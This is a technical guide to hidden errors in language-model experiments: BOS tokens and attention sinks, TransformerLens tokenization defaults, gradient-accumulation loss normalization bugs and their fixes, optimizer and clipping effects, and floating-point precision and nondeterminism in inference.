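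When a model trained without a BOS token runs without one, the loss is normal and the attention sink forms on the first ordinary token, which can mislead interpretability studies. Suppose a study of factual recall uses prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and records the activation at "Paris". That activation may mostly reflect the word's position. The activation at the same word later in a sentence would be quite different, and the researcher might attribute the difference to context.

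When a model trained without the token receives one anyway, the loss may barely change, as in the first row of the table. That test is favourable because the model had already seen the separator in training. Some models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, have no BOS token, according to *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* (2025), an article on Hugging Face's site. Software that requires a BOS token must then insert some other token, and the choice could affect results. The inserted token also shifts every later token by one position, so a script that looks for a word at position 5 will read the word before it.

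A doubled BOS token occurs when the chat template includes one and the tokenizer adds another. The article shows this with Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, whose BOS token has the ID 5. A short conversation that should begin with 5, 255000 instead begins with 5, 5, 255000. The other token IDs are unchanged, so the extra token is easy to miss when glancing at the decoded text.

In models with rotary position encoding, which include Llama, Gemma and most other recent open models, an extra BOS token has the same activations as the original, apart from rounding. Rotary encoding changes the attention weights according to position but leaves the vectors that attention adds up unchanged. At the extra BOS token, each head averages two identical vectors, so its output is the same as at the original, however the weight is divided. The same holds in every later layer. A script that discards only the first position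 therefore leaves an equally massive activation in the data.

Text further along is affected too. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to a single BOS token and 20% to the text. If a second BOS token is added and both copies get equal weight, their combined share becomes $1.6/1.8$, or about 89%, and the text's share falls to about 11%. The model will usually still write fluent answers, so a doubled token is more likely to show up as a slightly lower score than as an obvious failure.

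### When nobody has documented the choice

For some models, it is unclear whether the input should start with a BOS token. SmolLM2 is a family of small models from Hugging Face with an architecture based on Llama's. In *Is there no BOS token?*, viktoroo encoded the word "test" with the SmolLM2-135M tokenizer and got a single ID, 2129. The Llama 3 tokenizer gave 128000, its BOS token, followed by 1985. viktoroo asked whether this difference is a bug and whether users should add the token themselves.

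Whether a model needs a BOS token depends on its training data, so neither a similar architecture nor a tokenizer that defines a BOS token settles the question. The *Gotchas* article shows that the tokenizer for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini defines one but leaves it out of both plain text and chats.

A researcher can measure whether a model needs the BOS token by computing the loss on a few hundred ordinary passages with and without it. She should compare only the tokens that both runs predict, because with the BOS token the model also has to predict the first token of the passage from no context, which adds a large loss that the other run doesn't have. A gap of about 0.01, like the one in the last two rows of the table, means that including the token hardly affects predictions. A gap of several units means the model needs it.

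The test passages should have the same format as the model's training text. When Marin, an open project, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, the loss rose on some evaluation sets in phases when it fell on others. The cause was a difference in preprocessing, since texts in some of the sets always ended with a space and the training data did not. A similar mismatch in the test passages could hide the effect of a BOS token or be mistaken for it.

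### The default in TransformerLens

TransformerLens, the library our researcher uses to record activations, adds a BOS token to text by default, even for models trained without one. Its documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* explains that attention heads often use the first position as a resting place and lose information from the token there, so adding a BOS token "empirically seems to give better results". The results of Barbero and colleagues make this plausible. In the table's model without a BOS token, 65% of heads still formed a sink, though only 28% did in a version whose tokens could not attend to earlier documents. Adding a BOS token keeps such sinks from falling on a real word.

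TransformerLens's default of prepending a beginning-of-sequence token is sensible for interpretability, but it means that the same model can receive different input in TransformerLens and elsewhere. If a researcher uses Transformers to measure how often a Qwen model agrees with false claims, then passes the same strings to TransformerLens, the TransformerLens input has an extra token at the start. The default can vary by model, and it is off for BLOOM, a multilingual open model. An explicit `prepend_bos` argument overrides any default.

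The setting applies only to strings. If a researcher passes a list of token IDs, TransformerLens uses it unchanged. Two people can therefore run the same prompt through the same model in the same library and get different activations because one passed text and the other passed token IDs. If a researcher passes a string that a chat template has already formatted with a BOS token, the default can add a second one.

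TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module* explains that some tokenizers, including Llama's, split text differently depending on whether they add the BOS token themselves or receive it as part of the text. TransformerLens therefore normally sets tokenizers to add it. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) turns this setting off for OLMo, Qwen3 and Phi models. According to its notes, the library then adds or removes the token itself to match the user's choice. The easiest way to confirm that it did is to compare the token IDs from TransformerLens with those from Transformers.

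The default causes errors when a researcher tokenizes a fragment of a larger prompt. Suppose she wants to compare the model's logits for " Paris" and " Rome" as the next token. She tokenizes each word and takes the first ID from each list. With the default on, both lists begin with the BOS token, so she compares that token's logit with itself and gets a difference of exactly zero on every prompt. If the default is on for only one of the two lookups, the difference won't be zero, and she may report it.

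Counting a fragment's tokens to find a position in a prompt can also lead to the wrong one. If a prompt's opening phrase has 6 tokens, the default gives a count of 7 because it includes the BOS token. In a token list without a BOS token, that count points one token too far along, perhaps at a full stop instead of the word a probe was meant to read. The notes in the TransformerLens code attribute most off-by-one position errors to this default and recommend passing `prepend_bos=False` for any fragment.

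Joining separately tokenized fragments puts a BOS token in the middle of the text. The TransformerLens documentation warns about this for users who run the first half of a prompt, store the attention results and later supply the second half as a new string. The AI chip maker Cerebras avoids the same problem in its code for preparing fill-in-the-middle data, which trains a model to supply a missing stretch of text. The code splits a document and tokenizes the chunks again, so it first turns off the tokenizer's BOS setting and adds the token later if needed.

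### How one activation distorts the results

Take a text of 100 tokens and look at one layer's residual stream. Suppose the activations at 99 positions each have a norm (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) of 100, and the one at the BOS token has a norm of 3,000, nearly all in a single coordinate. The average norm is

$$\frac{99 \times 100 + 3000}{100} = 129,$$

although no position has a norm near 129. Squaring makes the distortion worse. The 99 ordinary activations together have a squared norm of 990,000, and the BOS token alone has 9,000,000, which is 90% of the total.

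The beginning-of-sequence (BOS) activation can inflate the scores of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers use the entries as candidates for the concepts a model represents, and often judge an autoencoder by how much of the activations it reproduces. The BOS activation is always the same, so one dictionary entry can rebuild it. If it accounts for 90% of the total squared norm, an autoencoder with only that entry would score 90% while capturing nothing about the text. One that rebuilt the BOS activation perfectly and reproduced 80% of the squared norm of every other activation would score 98%.

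The BOS token can also change what the autoencoder learns. Training code often rescales activations to a standard size by dividing them by the root of their average squared norm. Here that root is $\sqrt{99{,}900}$, or about 316, instead of the 100 it would be without the BOS token, so the ordinary activations end up about a third of the intended size. Many autoencoders are trained to minimize the sum of a squared reconstruction error and a penalty on how strongly the dictionary entries are active. Shrinking the activations by a factor of 3.16 divides the error by 10 but the penalty by only 3.16, so the penalty weighs about three times as heavily on ordinary tokens as the researcher intended. She would find fewer active entries than expected and might conclude that the model represents the text more simply than it does.

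The steering vector that our researcher subtracts from the residual stream can go wrong in a different way. Suppose she computes it from averages over all tokens of each prompt, and the prompts with a false claim have 20 tokens each while the others have 25. In the coordinate where the BOS activation is 3,000, the averages are 150 and 120 if every other token has a zero there. The difference of 30 reflects only prompt length.

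If the real difference between the groups has a norm of 10 and lies in other coordinates, the combined vector has a norm of

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2} \approx 31.6,$$

and 90% of its squared norm comes from prompt length. Its cosine similarity with the direction she wanted, which would be 1 if they matched, is $10/31.6$, or about 0.32. As with a direction that partly represents the chat template, subtracting this vector could still change the model's answers and seem to confirm her conclusion.

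A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, would have the same problem. Trained on these averages, it could separate the two groups perfectly by checking whether one coordinate is nearer to 150 or 120. It would stay perfectly accurate on new prompts from the same set, because they would have the same difference in length, but it would fail on prompts of other lengths.

If every prompt has the same number of tokens, the BOS activation contributes equally to both averages and cancels out. Recording only the last token's activation also avoids the problem. Otherwise, the researcher should leave the BOS position out of averages, norms and training data, or the first ordinary token if the model runs without a BOS token.

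Finding BOS positions by token ID is safer than dropping the first column of the data. When prompts of different lengths share a batch, the software may pad the shorter ones on the left, which puts the BOS token after the padding. A doubled BOS token or a joined text fragment also leaves a BOS token outside the first column. If a researcher trains a probe or autoencoder without these positions, she also needs to exclude them when she applies it to new text, since its training data contained no activations of that size.

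## Checking how the training loss is normalized

Once the tokens and loss mask are correct, our researcher starts fine-tuning, with the Trainer set to accumulate gradients over 4 micro-batches of 8 conversations each. Until October 2024, this setting also changed how much each token counted towards the update.

### The average of averages

Suppose an update uses $G$ micro-batches. Micro-batch $k$ has $n_k$ target tokens, meaning tokens that count towards the loss, and their losses add up to $S_k$. The loss for the whole batch is the total loss divided by the total number of targets:

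$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

The old Trainer used a different formula. For each micro-batch, the model's built-in loss function returned the mean loss, $\ell_k = S_k/n_k$, and the Trainer averaged these means:

$$L_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k \ell_k.$$

The two formulas agree if every micro-batch has the same number of targets. If one micro-batch has 10 targets and a mean loss of 3.0, and another has 90 targets and a mean loss of 1.0, the total loss is $30 + 90 = 120$ over 100 targets, so the correct loss is 1.2. Averaging the two means gives 2.0.

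Each token should have a weight of 1/100. The naive formula instead gives a token in the short micro-batch a weight of $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{10} = 1/20$ and a token in the long micro-batch a weight of $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{90} = 1/180$, so a token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much.

The size and sign of the error depend on how token count and mean loss vary together. Writing a bar for the average over micro-batches, and using $S_k = n_k \ell_k$,

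$$L_{\text{naive}} - L_{\text{correct}} = \bar{\ell} - \frac{\overline{n\ell}}{\bar{n}} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n,\ell)}{\bar{n}},$$

where $\operatorname{Cov}(n,\ell) = \overline{n\ell} - \bar{n}\,\bar{\ell}$ is the covariance. It is negative when micro-batches with more targets tend to have lower mean losses. In the example it is $60 - 50 \times 2 = -40$, and dividing by the mean count of 50 gives the gap of 0.8. If the short micro-batch had the mean loss of 1.0 and the long one 3.0, the naive loss would still be 2.0, but the correct loss would be 2.8.

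The optimizer uses the gradient, and the same formula holds for each component of the gradient if $\ell_k$ stands for that component's mean in micro-batch $k$. Two runs can therefore have the same loss and still train differently, so matching loss curves don't rule out the fault. If both micro-batches had a mean loss of 2.0, for example, the two formulas would give the same loss, but each token in the short micro-batch would still count nine times as much in the gradient.

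### Higher or lower

Unsloth found that its training loss was always higher with more accumulation steps, and offered a proof that this must happen. The proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss. It fails without that assumption, and a real text's total loss grows with its length. If the two micro-batches in the example each had a total loss of 60, the short one would have a mean of 6.0 and the long one about 0.67, so the naive loss would be 3.33 instead of 1.2. With equal totals, the covariance can never be positive, so the naive loss can never be too low. Elsewhere in the same post, Unsloth correctly writes that the naive loss can be "higher or lower".

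For ordinary documents, the loss is more likely to be too high than too low. The opening tokens of a text are hard to predict because they have little context, and they make up a larger share of a short text. For conversations, the loss can be too low. If the reply is "Yes.", two of its three targets are the full stop and the closing marker, which are easy to predict, so its mean loss may be lower than that of a long reply full of names and figures.

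The effect depends on the number of targets, which can differ a lot from the length of the text. A long conversation with a one-word reply counts as a short example. If our researcher's short replies are mostly blunt ("No, that's wrong.") and her long ones are polite explanations, the old Trainer would have pushed her model towards bluntness. She might then have concluded that polite disagreement is hard to teach.

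The fault matters much less in pretraining. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces it to pretraining code, which packs text so that every micro-batch has the same number of targets. The covariance is then zero and the average of averages is correct, so Unsloth's claim that the issue also harms everyone's pretraining is too broad. In fine-tuning, prompts and replies vary in length, so the counts almost never match. Packing several examples into one row doesn't guarantee equal counts either. Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization* gives an example where one GPU has 900 valid tokens and another has 100.

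Larger micro-batches reduce the problem because long and short examples average out. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (Song, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a dataset of tokenized speech, the standard deviation of length is 31% of the mean for single examples. For the total tokens in a random batch of 64, it is 3.8%, about what dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ predicts. The problem is worst with a micro-batch of one example, which is common when fine-tuning a large model on a single GPU.

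### How the error lasted until 2024

The library had trouble with this step as early as November 2018, when it was still a PyTorch version of Google's BERT model. That month, thomwolf (2018) listed several corrections to its example scripts, including one for an accumulated loss that "was not averaged over the accumulation steps". Anyone who switched accumulation on would therefore have had to change other settings to compensate. Averaging over the steps corrected the overall scale, but it doesn't give every token equal weight.

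Unsloth credits someone it names only as Zhaofeng with discovering the weighting error in 2021. Benjamin Marie found the mismatch again in October 2024, about a week before Unsloth's post of 15 October. In between, the symptom was easy to mistake for rounding error. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user training an image-captioning model split the same 64 examples in two ways. The loss on the first iteration was 4.0953 with 4 accumulation steps and 4.0978 with 16.

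Unsloth found that accumulating in FP32 did not remove the gap, which is evidence against the popular explanation that adding many small numbers caused rounding errors. Unsloth then trained on the summed loss without dividing by any token count, and the loss curves coincided for all the ways of splitting a batch of 16, so the error had to be in the division rather than the addition.

Many users also believed that gradient accumulation was exactly equivalent to a full batch, according to danielhanchen (2024), who announced the fix on Reddit on 21 October. The original 2017 paper had shown only that accumulation works in expectation.

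The repair gives the loss function the total number of targets in all the micro-batches for an update. The function adds up the token losses in each micro-batch and divides by that total, so the results add up to the correct loss. The Trainer needs the total before it processes the first micro-batch. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) shows how to get it by fetching all the micro-batches in advance and counting their targets.

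A Transformers version of 4.46.0 or later does not establish that a run used the correct loss, because each model in the library had its own copy of the loss code. LinkedIn's Liger-Kernel, a package of faster replacements for parts of Transformers, treats 4.46.0 as the first version with the new loss. ArthurZucker (2024) opened the main change on 16 October, and Unsloth reported the next day that it had worked with Hugging Face on the Trainer. Hugging Face planned to update the most popular models first and then ask contributors to help with the rest. Mistral's model code needed a separate patch, which a contributor wrote on 2 November.

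### How much difference it makes

Unsloth measured the bug's effect on trained weights using LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. It trained one adapter with full batches of 16 and others with the same batch split across different numbers of accumulation steps, then computed the norm of the difference in weights. The norm rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps increased. Unsloth attributes 0.0068 to floating-point rounding, so these differences are about three to four times the rounding noise.

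The post doesn't give the norm of the adapter's weights, so readers can't tell whether 0.0286 is a large change or a tiny one. According to the post, the fix also reduces the error by more than an order of magnitude. That would bring 0.0286 below 0.003, which is less than the supposed rounding error of 0.0068, so the 0.0068 probably includes something besides rounding. danielhanchen adds that LoRA training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, suffered "a significant penalty" from accumulation, but the post gives no score.

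muellerzr reproduced the error with the small model SmolLM-135M on a few hundred passages of WikiText. A run with batches of 8 and a run with two micro-batches of 4 had similar loss curves that didn't coincide. After the fix they agreed to about five decimal places. The published code also contains a silent bug of its own. The function that prepares the batches moves the labels one place, and the loss function then moves them again, so the model learns to predict the token after next. Both runs have this fault, so the comparison is still valid, and the baseline's loss curve looked smooth enough to raise no suspicion.

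Limozin and colleagues provide the best evidence on benchmark scores. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, using OpenRLHF, an open training library that had the same loss error. Their setup also triggered a second accumulation bug in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many GPUs. They fixed each bug separately, then both together, and compared the results with those from verl, an independently written training library. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three runs.

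| Training code | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss repaired | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed optimizer repaired | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

Fixing the loss alone raised the score by 0.8 points, which is no more than the spread between runs with identical settings. With three runs each, the gain could be chance. When the optimizer was also fixed, fixing the loss raised the score by 0.6 points with a smaller spread, which is better evidence of a small real effect.

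The DeepSpeed bug did much more damage. DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer in CPU memory to save space on the GPU. From September 2024, its code for this setting copied gradients to the optimizer only after the first micro-batch. The GPU still added up the later gradients correctly, but the optimizer never received them. With four micro-batches, three quarters of each batch had no effect on the weights, and no error message appeared. The fix moved one function call so that it runs after every micro-batch.

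The two bugs also affected the training curves differently. The DeepSpeed bug shifted the average loss and lowered the gradient norms. The loss bug barely changed the average but made the loss vary more from step to step. This can happen, according to the covariance formula, when long and short examples have similar mean losses. The errors then have no consistent sign and mostly cancel over time, but each update still uses the wrong weights.

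A wrong loss weighting can also lead researchers to explain a real gain incorrectly. Some speech researchers train on short recordings first. Song and colleagues tested this on a model with 87 million parameters. They compared ordinary random batches with a first pass through the data in which each batch held pieces of similar length. Grouping by length lowered perplexity (the exponential of the mean loss) from 31.857 to 31.682, averaged over eight training runs.

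This experiment didn't use gradient accumulation, but the training code divided each batch's loss by that batch's token count, so tokens in batches of short pieces had more weight. On average, the shortest quarter of pieces had 2.87 times the weight of the longest quarter. When the experimenters gave every token the same weight, the gain disappeared, with perplexity at 31.856 for random batches and 31.880 for grouping. Someone who skipped this test would have credited the grouping itself for the best score, which actually came from the unequal weights and was only about half a percent better.

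### Equal weight for every example

In a Hacker News discussion of Unsloth's post, user xcodevn argued that the old behaviour was "a feature, not a bug", because it weighted every example equally, whereas the fix weights every token equally. oergiR replied that the fix maximizes the probability of the training data, while the old formula fairly arbitrarily raises some probabilities to a power above one and others to a power below one. In the example with 10 and 90 tokens, the powers are 5 and about 0.56.

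Weighting each example equally is a legitimate choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from ratings and rewards, gives the example of a 5-token sequence with a mean loss of 2.8 and a 10-token sequence with a mean loss of 1.9. Averaging per sequence gives 2.35, and averaging per token gives 2.2. According to the book, averaging per sequence seems intuitively best in reinforcement learning because what matters is whether the whole answer was good.

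Fireworks AI, a company that sells model training, weights each token equally by default in ordinary fine-tuning. For direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, it weights each pair equally.

But the old Trainer gave examples equal weight only when each micro-batch held a single example. With 8 examples per micro-batch, it gave the micro-batches equal weight, so an example's weight depended on which other examples were in its micro-batch. Without accumulation, all tokens had equal weight, as Unsloth's Daniel Han pointed out in the same discussion. For example, if two texts with 1 and 100 target tokens are in a single batch, every token has a weight of 1/101. If each text is its own micro-batch, the single token in the first has a weight of 1/2 and each token in the second has a weight of 1/200.

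A setting that people used to save memory therefore also changed the training objective. A researcher who wants to weight examples equally should compute each example's mean loss and average over all the examples in the update, which gives the same result however she splits the batch. The choice of weighting determines how much our researcher's short replies influence the model, so she should report it with her other training settings.

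### Defects after the repair

The October 2024 fix covered only the micro-batches on one GPU. Researchers often split a batch over several GPUs, and the software averages the gradients they compute. In *Add DDP token averaging for equivalent non-parallel training similar to #34191*, sbwww pointed out that each GPU still divided by its own token count. This is the same error with GPUs in place of micro-batches, so the covariance formula applies unchanged.

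Correcting this error takes two steps. First, the GPUs exchange their token counts so that each can divide by the total. Second, muellerzr's code multiplies the loss by the number of GPUs. Without this step, the result on 8 GPUs would be 8 times too small, because the software averages the gradients across GPUs. The exchange takes time, and muellerzr found that results were already very close without it, so muellerzr leaves the decision to the user. That experiment used much larger batches than the single-GPU runs, which makes the token counts more even. Skipping the exchange is riskier with one or two examples per GPU.

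The Trainer had a similar problem during evaluation. ba144220, in *[Trainer] Eval loss depends on batch size (with solution)* measured the loss of Qwen2.5-3B on the same 512 texts from a web dataset at different batch sizes. The loss was 2.414 with one text per batch, 2.340 with two, 2.299 with four, 2.298 with eight and 2.296 with sixteen, so perplexity fell from about 11.2 to 9.9. This drop fits the idea that short documents have higher mean losses, and the loss barely changes beyond four texts per batch.

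This dependence on batch size could easily distort a comparison between models. Larger models need smaller evaluation batches to fit in memory, so their losses would look worse than they are. ba144220 proposed averaging within each text and then across texts, which makes the loss independent of batch size. The result equals the loss at a batch size of one, so a short text counts as much as a long one. To get the loss per token, a researcher can sum the token losses over the whole evaluation set and divide by the total number of tokens.

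The repair also led to confusion over how the Trainer scales the loss. In Transformers 4.46.1, users saw losses that were far too large when they turned on accumulation. One of them reported in the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?* that the Trainer multiplied the loss by the number of accumulation steps. muellerzr explained in the discussion of ArthurZucker's change that this was intentional. Accelerate, the Hugging Face package that runs the gradient computation, always divides by the number of steps, so the Trainer multiplied first to cancel the division. The forum user no longer saw the multiplied loss in a development version of 4.47.0.

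This arrangement works only if the Trainer correctly accounts for whether a model's loss function divides by the total token count. Each model's code declares this, and a mistaken assumption causes the loss to be divided one time too many or too few. In 2025, people who trained Qwen3-VL or Gemma 3 with Unsloth's software on Transformers 4.57 got a loss that had been scaled twice because of the declarations in those models' code.

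Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the correct one, caused the opposite mistake. When a user switches it on, a separate function in the Trainer computes the loss instead of the model. The Trainer skipped its division by the number of accumulation steps because the model was marked as using the total token count. But the smoothing function never received that count and returned the mean for each micro-batch. The gradient was therefore the sum of the micro-batch means, about eight times too large with eight accumulation steps. Tokens were also weighted unequally, as in the original bug.

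A custom loss function can also reintroduce the original bug. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, the Trainer supplies the total count only if the function has an argument named `num_items_in_batch`, and otherwise divides the loss by the number of accumulation steps. A function that returns the mean over its micro-batch therefore produces the average of averages again, in any version of the library.

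The total itself had a smaller error. No position in a text predicts its first token, so a text of 10 tokens has 9 targets. The Trainer counted all 10 until transformers' *Fix num_items_in_batch over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected this in May 2026. The miscount would have made the loss 10% too small for texts of 10 tokens and 0.2% too small for texts of 500. It didn't affect chat training with a mask on the prompt, because the mask had already excluded the first token. It also didn't change the relative weights of tokens within an update. muellerzr's demonstration code has the same error, but its loss curves still agreed after the fix because the miscount was in both runs.

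Other training libraries have had versions of the fault. According to Limozin and colleagues, verl fixed its loss in November 2025, while OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, another popular fine-tuning package, still had the error when the paper came out in April 2026. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* describes how the company designed its reinforcement learning losses to avoid the error. In its example, two micro-batches have 10 and 6 tokens, so averaging their mean losses would give each token in the smaller one 1.67 times the weight of a token in the larger one.

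The `token_mean` option in SkyRL, another reinforcement learning library, needed a similar repair. In March 2026, justinvyu (2026), in *[skyrl-train] Implement loss reduction via advantage normalization and fix token_mean reduction strategy*, proposed moving the division out of the loss function. In this kind of training, the code multiplies each token's loss by its advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. Dividing every advantage by the total token count beforehand therefore has the same effect as dividing the loss at the end. The loss function then only adds, so the result is the same however the software splits the batch. The proposal also multiplies the loss by the number of parallel workers, to compensate for the software averaging their gradients when it should add them.

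### When the optimizer hides a scaling error

A gradient that is eight times too large sounds disastrous, but in many training runs it would hardly matter. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient $g_t$ and a running average $v_t$ of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

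It then changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_t = -\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, often $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. If every gradient in the run is $c$ times too large, $\hat{m}_t$ is $c$ times too large and so is $\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}$. The factor cancels, and the weights change as they should, except where the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ matters. AdamW's weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, is separate from the gradient and doesn't change either. With plain gradient descent, by contrast, every step would be $c$ times too long.

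The factor cancels only if it stays the same throughout the run. Suppose the researcher stops a run, upgrades to a library version that corrects an eightfold error, and resumes from her saved optimizer state. The new gradients are an eighth of the old size, but $v_t$ still reflects the old ones. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, their effect takes a few thousand steps to fade, and the updates are too small until then.

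The original bug changed the loss weights of tokens relative to one another, which altered the direction of the gradient, so Adam doesn't cancel it. But the nine-to-one ratio doesn't carry over directly to the model's weights. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio of two loss weights is not the ratio of the resulting AdamW updates, because the updates also depend on the running averages.

Gradient clipping can turn a harmless scaling error into a harmful one. To protect a run from occasional huge gradients, most training code limits the norm of the whole gradient to a threshold $\tau$, often 1:

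$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

The clipping threshold is fixed, so it doesn't scale with the error. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two updates should have gradient norms of 0.2 and 0.8. Clipping changes neither, and the second has four times as much influence on Adam's running averages. If an error makes both gradients eight times too large, their norms are 1.6 and 6.4, and clipping reduces both to 1. Adam then gives the two updates equal influence. If this happens at every step, the run effectively ignores gradient size, so the training method differs from the one the researcher describes in her paper.

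If the gradient is too small, clipping restrains bad batches too little. For example, if a typical gradient has a norm of 0.5 and a rare bad batch produces one of 10, clipping to a norm of 1 should reduce the bad gradient to twice the typical size. If an error divides every gradient by eight, the norms become 0.0625 and 1.25, and clipping reduces the second to 1, or 16 times the typical size. Adam removes the overall scale but not that ratio, so the bad batch does far more damage than clipping should have allowed.

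Our researcher can check for these errors by logging the gradient norm before clipping. On one fixed batch, with the same starting weights and with dropout and other randomness switched off, the norm should be nearly the same whether she uses 4 micro-batches of 8 or 16 of 2. If it rises or falls in proportion to the number of micro-batches, the code has the wrong overall scale. She should also print the number of targets in each micro-batch and calculate the correct loss for one update by hand. If the counts are all equal, she needs a batch where they differ, because equal counts hide the original bug.

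## Checking numerical precision and hardware backends

Many people wrongly blamed rounding for the gradient accumulation error, but rounding does change results in other parts of an experiment, sometimes enough to alter an answer. The number format our researcher chose for loading her model determines how coarsely her software rounds.

### How coarse each format is

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. If a format has $m$ mantissa bits, the values it can represent between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are evenly spaced, with a step of

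$$2^{\,e-m}.$$

The step therefore doubles each time the numbers pass a power of two.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Step from 16 to 32 | Step from 4,096 to 8,192 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000002 | 0.0005 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.016 | 4 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.125 | 32 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |

BF16 uses three more bits for the exponent than FP16, which gives it the range of FP32 but makes its steps eight times as coarse as those of FP16. FP16 can't represent very large or very small numbers. The activation of about 3,000 at the first position in GPT-2 fits in FP16, but a normalization layer squares its inputs, and 9 million is far beyond FP16's limit. Model code therefore often does the squaring in FP32.

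Suppose the two highest logits at the start of a reply are 20.06 for "No" and 20.00 for "Yes". FP32 keeps them distinct, as does FP16, which stores them as 20.0625 and 20. In BF16, the nearest available values are 20 and 20.125, so both logits become 20. Greedy decoding, which picks the token with the highest logit, then has to break the tie with a rule unrelated to the text, such as taking the token with the lower ID. If that token is "Yes", the model agrees with the user when it should have disagreed. The rule favours the same token every time, so running more prompts won't average the error away.

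Interpretability researchers often measure how much an intervention changes the difference between two logits. In BF16, that difference is always a multiple of 0.125 when both logits are between 16 and 32. A true difference of 0.06 appears as 0 if the logits are 20.06 and 20.00, but as 0.125 if they are 20.10 and 20.04. If the logits fall at random points between the steps, a difference of 0.06 appears as 0 about 52% of the time and as 0.125 the rest. The average over many prompts is then about right, although every individual measurement is wrong. A researcher who switches off attention heads one at a time and ranks them by their effect on one prompt would find many tied at exactly zero.

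Computing the logits in FP32 from the last layer's activations removes the ties and takes little extra compute. Converting the logits to FP32 after they have been rounded doesn't restore the lost digits. FP32 logits also still carry rounding errors from earlier layers, where storing a result in BF16 can change it by up to 0.4%. The absolute error is largest where the activations are largest. Near 3,000, adjacent BF16 values are 16 apart, so a layer that adds 5 to such a number leaves it unchanged.

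### Token positions

BF16 represents every whole number up to 256, then only even numbers up to 512, and the gap keeps doubling at each power of two. Between 4,096 and 8,191 it represents only multiples of 32, so positions 4,100 and 4,110 both become 4,096 when stored in BF16. Rotary encoding turns the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position. Tokens with the same rounded position get the same angle, so attention can no longer use the angle to tell which came first. A short test prompt won't reveal this error because BF16 represents its positions exactly.

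A single PyTorch command converts all the floating-point numbers stored with a model, and this may also round its table of rotary frequencies. A frequency of 0.8 radians per token becomes 0.80078 in BF16. The resulting error in the angle between two tokens grows with their distance, from 0.008 radians at 10 positions, which hardly matters, to 3.1 radians, or about half a turn, at 4,000 positions. Code should therefore keep positions as integers or FP32 numbers and compute the angles in FP32, whatever format the rest of the model uses.

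Training in BF16 has a related problem. Rotary encoding is meant to depend only on the distance between two tokens, but *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) found that in BF16 it deviates from this, and more so as the context gets longer. The first token contributes much of the error, perhaps because many attention heads use it as a sink. The paper's fix gives the first token a fixed position and makes it visible to every document in a training context. This improved long-context performance in three types of model.

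### The same prompt in a different batch

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order in which numbers are added. In Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which explains how this makes language models give different answers to identical requests. In one of its examples, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums.

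A language model's output can vary between runs because the inference server groups whatever requests arrive together, and the size of the group changes how the server adds numbers. A common explanation is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of additions, but this is mostly wrong for language models. The post multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and gets identical results every time. An inference server also gives the same output if it receives exactly the same set of requests.

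When a batch is large, each core can compute whole sums on its own. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the GPU program splits each sum across several cores and then combines the partial results. Attention has a similar problem with cached results. In the post's example, a program works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already in the cache and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes three blocks and two blocks, while handling all 128 tokens together takes four. These different groupings change the rounding but not the exact sum. A tiny discrepancy in an intermediate FP32 sum can then become a full step in BF16 if the sum lies near the midpoint between two BF16 values.

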